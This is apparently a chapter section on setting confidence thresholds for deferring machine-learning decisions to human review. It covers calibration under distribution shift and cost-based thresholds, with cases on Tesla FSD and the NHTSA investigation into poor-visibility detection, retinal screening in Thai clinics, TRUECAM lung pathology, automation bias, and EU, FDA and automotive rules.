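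### Deriving the threshold from costs

Suppose a wrong automatic answer costs 100 and a review by a person costs 5, in any unit. If the model's confidence c is calibrated, answering costs 100(1 − c) on average, while deferring always costs 5. Deferring is cheaper when 100(1 − c) is more than 5, so the system should defer below 95% confidence. In general, the threshold is

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{C_{\text{review}}}{C_{\text{error}}}$$

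This formula assumes that reviewers are always right. If they get 3% of the deferred cases wrong, the expected cost of a review rises to 5 + 0.03 × 100 = 8, and the threshold drops to 92%.

The formula also assumes the model is calibrated, which may not hold after a distribution shift. If the model reports 96% confidence on images from a new scanner but is right on only 80% of them, the system still answers automatically instead of sending them for review. Each answer costs 20 on average instead of the expected 4, while a review would have cost 5. The table compares this case with three others.

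| Confidence | Chance of being right | Action | Average cost | Cost of the better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 96% | Answer | 4 | 4 |
| 96% | 80% | Answer | 20 | 5 |
| 90% | 99% | Defer | 5 | 1 |
| 80% | 60% | Defer | 5 | 5 |

In the last row the model is overconfident by 20 points, but this does no harm because it would defer even if it were calibrated. Miscalibration matters only when it puts an image on the wrong side of the threshold. An unnecessary review then adds at most 5 to the loss, while an unwarranted answer can add up to 95. Expected calibration error (ECE) accounts for neither the threshold nor this asymmetry, so a model with a higher ECE can have a lower total loss.

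An operator can therefore learn a lot from labelling only the images just above the threshold. If the model is right on 160 of 200 images it answered with about 96% confidence, its true accuracy at that confidence level is 80%, give or take about 6 points, and answering such images automatically loses money.

A single confidence threshold isn't enough when some errors are worse than others. Suppose a missed cancer has a loss of 1,000, an unnecessary recall 10 and a review by a radiologist 5. If q is the probability of cancer, answering "healthy" has an expected loss of 1,000q and recalling the patient has an expected loss of 10(1 − q). Answering "healthy" therefore has the lowest expected loss only when q is below 0.5%, and an automatic recall has the lowest when q is above 50%. A scan that the model calls healthy with 99% confidence should go to a radiologist, while one it calls cancerous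 with 51% confidence can trigger a recall directly. Using these thresholds requires very small probabilities to be accurate, which is hard to check because errors at that level are rare.

### Slowing down and stopping

A moving car can't put a doubtful frame in a queue. One option is to slow down until it can stop within the distance it can see. If the car reacts after t seconds and brakes at a metres per second squared, its speed v has to satisfy

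$$v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d$$

where d is the distance at which it can still reliably detect an obstacle. With 60 metres of visibility, a reaction time of one second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the highest safe speed is about 82 km/h. If a driver has to take over and needs 2.5 seconds, it is 59 km/h. Overconfidence enters through d. A network that reports reliable detection at 60 metres but achieves it only at 30 will drive too fast in fog, however good its brakes are.

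Stopping by default can be dangerous on a freeway. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas that stopped in live freeway lanes in October 2025 with a driver-assistance system engaged. Other vehicles hit both cars, and both drivers died. Tesla blacked out the crash narratives in its reports to the regulator, so the reason the cars stopped is not public, and it may have had nothing to do with uncertainty in the vision system.

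### Tesla's detection of poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers and brakes using only cameras, and the driver is supposed to supervise it. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether FSD detects when visibility is too poor for its cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) opened this investigation, numbered EA26002, on March 18, 2026. It covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA is also looking at six more recent incidents that may be related. A preliminary evaluation, begun in October 2024, initially covered four crashes and about 2.4 million vehicles.

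NHTSA is investigating Tesla's degradation detection, a function meant to recognise when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and to warn the driver early enough to take over. Tesla introduced the function in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar from its cars. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more such crashes, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

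One would expect that combination when the warning and the perception depend on the same cameras. Glare that hides a car can also hide the evidence that something is missing, much as ensemble members trained on the same images can all miss the same object. Radar would fail for different reasons. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated July 2, NHTSA asks Tesla for everything connected with an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of cameras.

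The late warnings in the FSD crashes could have come from miscalibrated confidence, a well-calibrated score with a badly chosen threshold, or a good detector whose alert reached the driver too slowly. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks how the system identifies poor visibility, and gives confidence scores and sensor monitoring as two possibilities. NHTSA also tries to separate the possible causes of the late warnings by asking how much time passes from when the obstruction comes into view to when the system recognises it, from recognition to the alert, and from the alert to disengagement. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 metres during each second of delay.

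Warning drivers earlier causes more false alarms. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in 20 of every 10,000 minutes of driving, and a detector catches 18 of them but also sounds in 1% of the other minutes. The driver hears about 118 alarms, about 100 of them false, and may start to ignore them. NHTSA asks what Tesla changed to reduce false braking and slowdowns in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real cases. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

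Tesla maintains that the driver remains responsible. A footnote in its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) states that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the vehicle autonomous. According to KSL's *US agency raises concerns about Tesla Full Self-Driving social media posts*, the company told NHTSA that its owner's manual and other materials tell drivers the same thing. In April 2025, Tesla also announced a "direct photon-counting" method that it said eliminates the loss of performance in glare.

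Tesla's own analysis suggests a smaller benefit from the improvements. Tesla began updating degradation detection on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. It later told NHTSA that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla also claims more in its public statements than in its manual. In the July letter, NHTSA quotes a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, who wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to a video about trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight. NHTSA asks Tesla whether this and 14 other examples match what the system can do.

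A failure rate can't be calculated from nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, and neither the opening nor the closing summary gives the number of miles driven in fog or glare. Much of the evidence is also secret. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) concerns data on eight of the incidents, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records an earlier answer that has no public version.

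In July 2026, NHTSA still referred to an "alleged defect". Its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated August 6, gave Tesla until September 23 to answer eight of the 24 requests, including the one about alert thresholds. The investigation was then still in engineering analysis, which comes before any decision to seek a recall.

### Retinal screening in Thailand

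Google's eye-screening system rejected too many images. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examines its use at 11 Thai clinics. Nurses photographed the retinas of people with diabetes, and the system checked the images for damage that can lead to blindness. It was built to reject images below a set quality, and in the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838, or 21%.

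Many of the rejected photographs were dark or blurred, partly because most of the clinics had no room they could properly darken. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected photographs they thought were readable. The original procedure sent patients with ungradable photographs to an eye specialist, which could mean a long journey and a day without pay.

The developers had set a high bar, which the threshold formula justifies only if a review is a small burden, but most of the burden fell on patients. Google's team later changed the procedure so that specialists first looked at the rejected photographs together with the patient's records. The model's accuracy does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) later ran a prospective study of 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme and found that the system was correct about 95% of the time.

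### Lung-cancer slides

TRUECAM, which *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published in June 2026, builds rejection into several stages of a diagnosis. Its main task is to tell apart the two most common subtypes of non-small-cell lung cancer on digitised tissue slides. A slide is too large for a network to read at once, so the software cuts it into thousands of small tiles and combines the results:

1. A spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, the distance-preserving design described earlier, classifies the tiles and flags inputs that are unlike the training data.
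2. The system removes highly ambiguous tiles, such as those showing tissue that looks the same in both subtypes.
3. It combines the remaining tiles into a prediction for the whole slide.
4. Conformal prediction turns this into a set of subtypes that contains the right one at a chosen rate.

With only two subtypes, a laboratory can accept a set that contains one subtype as the answer and refer the slide to a pathologist when the set contains both. The laboratory can choose the error rate first and then see how many slides it has to refer, whereas the cost formula works in the other direction.

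The stages protect against different problems. Removing ambiguous tiles helps when a small tumour sits in a large slide of uninformative tissue, but not when the tumour itself looks unfamiliar, which the first stage is meant to catch. The conformal guarantee in the last stage can fail under shift, so a laboratory with a different stain would need to recalibrate on its own labelled slides or rely on the first stage to reject unfamiliar inputs. The developers tested TRUECAM on archived slides, which can't show how pathologists would handle the referrals.

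### How people respond to a displayed confidence

Many systems show a person the model's confidence and let that person decide. This works only if people rely on the model more when it is more likely to be right. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants who saw the model's confidence followed its advice more often when the confidence was high, but their final decisions were no more accurate than those of participants who didn't see it.

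One likely reason is that the same cases were hard for both people and the model. If a model is right on 60% of its low-confidence images and the reviewer is also right on 60%, handing those images to the reviewer doesn't improve accuracy. Deferral helps when people do better than the model on the deferred images, for example because fog reduces a network's accuracy more than a driver's. The participants were also not experts at the task, so a radiologist reading scans might benefit more.

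People can also trust a wrong answer because a machine gave it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

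This undermines the assumption that a review catches the model's errors. If a reviewer who sees the model's answer misses half its mistakes, and 40% of deferred answers are wrong, then 20% of the reviewed cases still end in error. With the costs used above, the average cost of a review rises from 5 to 5 + 20 = 25. A clinic can avoid some of these errors by hiding the model's answer until the reviewer has recorded an opinion, but reading then takes longer.

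### When many cases become uncertain at once

The review cost of 5 applies only while reviewers have time. Suppose a hospital reads 1,000 scans a day, defers 8% of them for review and has staff to review 100. A new scanner then raises the deferred share to 35%, or 350 scans a day, which is 250 more than staff can review. After five days the backlog is 1,250 scans, which would take more than 12 days to clear even if no new cases came in.

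Lowering the threshold would clear the queue, but the system would then answer more images on its own just when nobody knows how accurate it is. The cost formula seems to justify this change, since the threshold drops from 95% to 85% if delays raise the cost of a review from 5 to 15. It is still safer for the hospital to decide in advance at what deferral rate it will stop using automatic answers and return to its old way of working, and to keep enough staff to do so.

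The predicted probabilities of Guan and Zhou's pathology model bunched near 50% at the hospital where it performed worse. Guan and Zhou did not study deferral, but a fixed threshold would tend to defer more patches there, which is how such a surge can begin. Deferring those patches is the right response, but someone would still have to review them. The drifting scores of Google's mammography system in London would have had a similar effect if the system had not been running silently.

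The daily number of deferrals can signal a problem without any labels. With 1,000 scans a day and a usual deferral rate of 8%, chance alone should keep the count between about 63 and 97 on most days, so a count of 130 would need an explanation. A normal count does not rule out a problem, because a model can stay confident when it is wrong. The satellite encoders that stayed confident under cloud would have deferred few images while making many more errors.

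### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act imposes the most general duty. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that can affect this performance. Use with a different scanner is clearly foreseeable, so a maker of diagnostic software would find it hard to justify never testing for it. But the maker could satisfy the wording with a table of accuracies, because neither article mentions calibration.

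As adopted in 2024, the Act set these duties to start on August 2, 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. These articles largely don't apply to cars, because the Act leaves vehicles to the EU's separate approval rules.

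In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices agree on future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. Under guidance from December 2024, the plan should describe the intended changes, how the maker will test them and what effect they could have. A plan could in principle let the maker refit a threshold for each new scanner without a new application. Draft guidance from January 2025 recommends monitoring a device's performance after release, including changes in its input data. FDA guidance is not binding, and neither document sets a limit on calibration error for shifted images.

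For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken camera. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as low sun blinding a camera. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components. Developers who follow these documents are expected to find the conditions in which a system becomes unsafe and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They choose their own metrics and pass marks, so they may or may not test calibration in fog.

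European countries approve driver-assistance systems before sale, under rules that include UN Regulation 171. The Dutch authority approved FSD under that regulation in April 2026. Popa reports that the authority sealed its reasoning as a commercial secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it examined FSD's warnings in poor visibility. US law doesn't require approval before sale; manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the agency steps in when it suspects a defect.

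None of these rules expressly requires a test of calibration under shift. NHTSA's July letter in the Tesla case comes closest. In it, the agency requests the confidence value that triggers each alert, the counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, and the number of training and test examples with fog, glare or airborne dust. With counts broken down by condition, the agency could check whether a threshold that works in clear weather also works in fog. But the letter went to only one manufacturer, after nine crashes, and it sets no standard for the answers.
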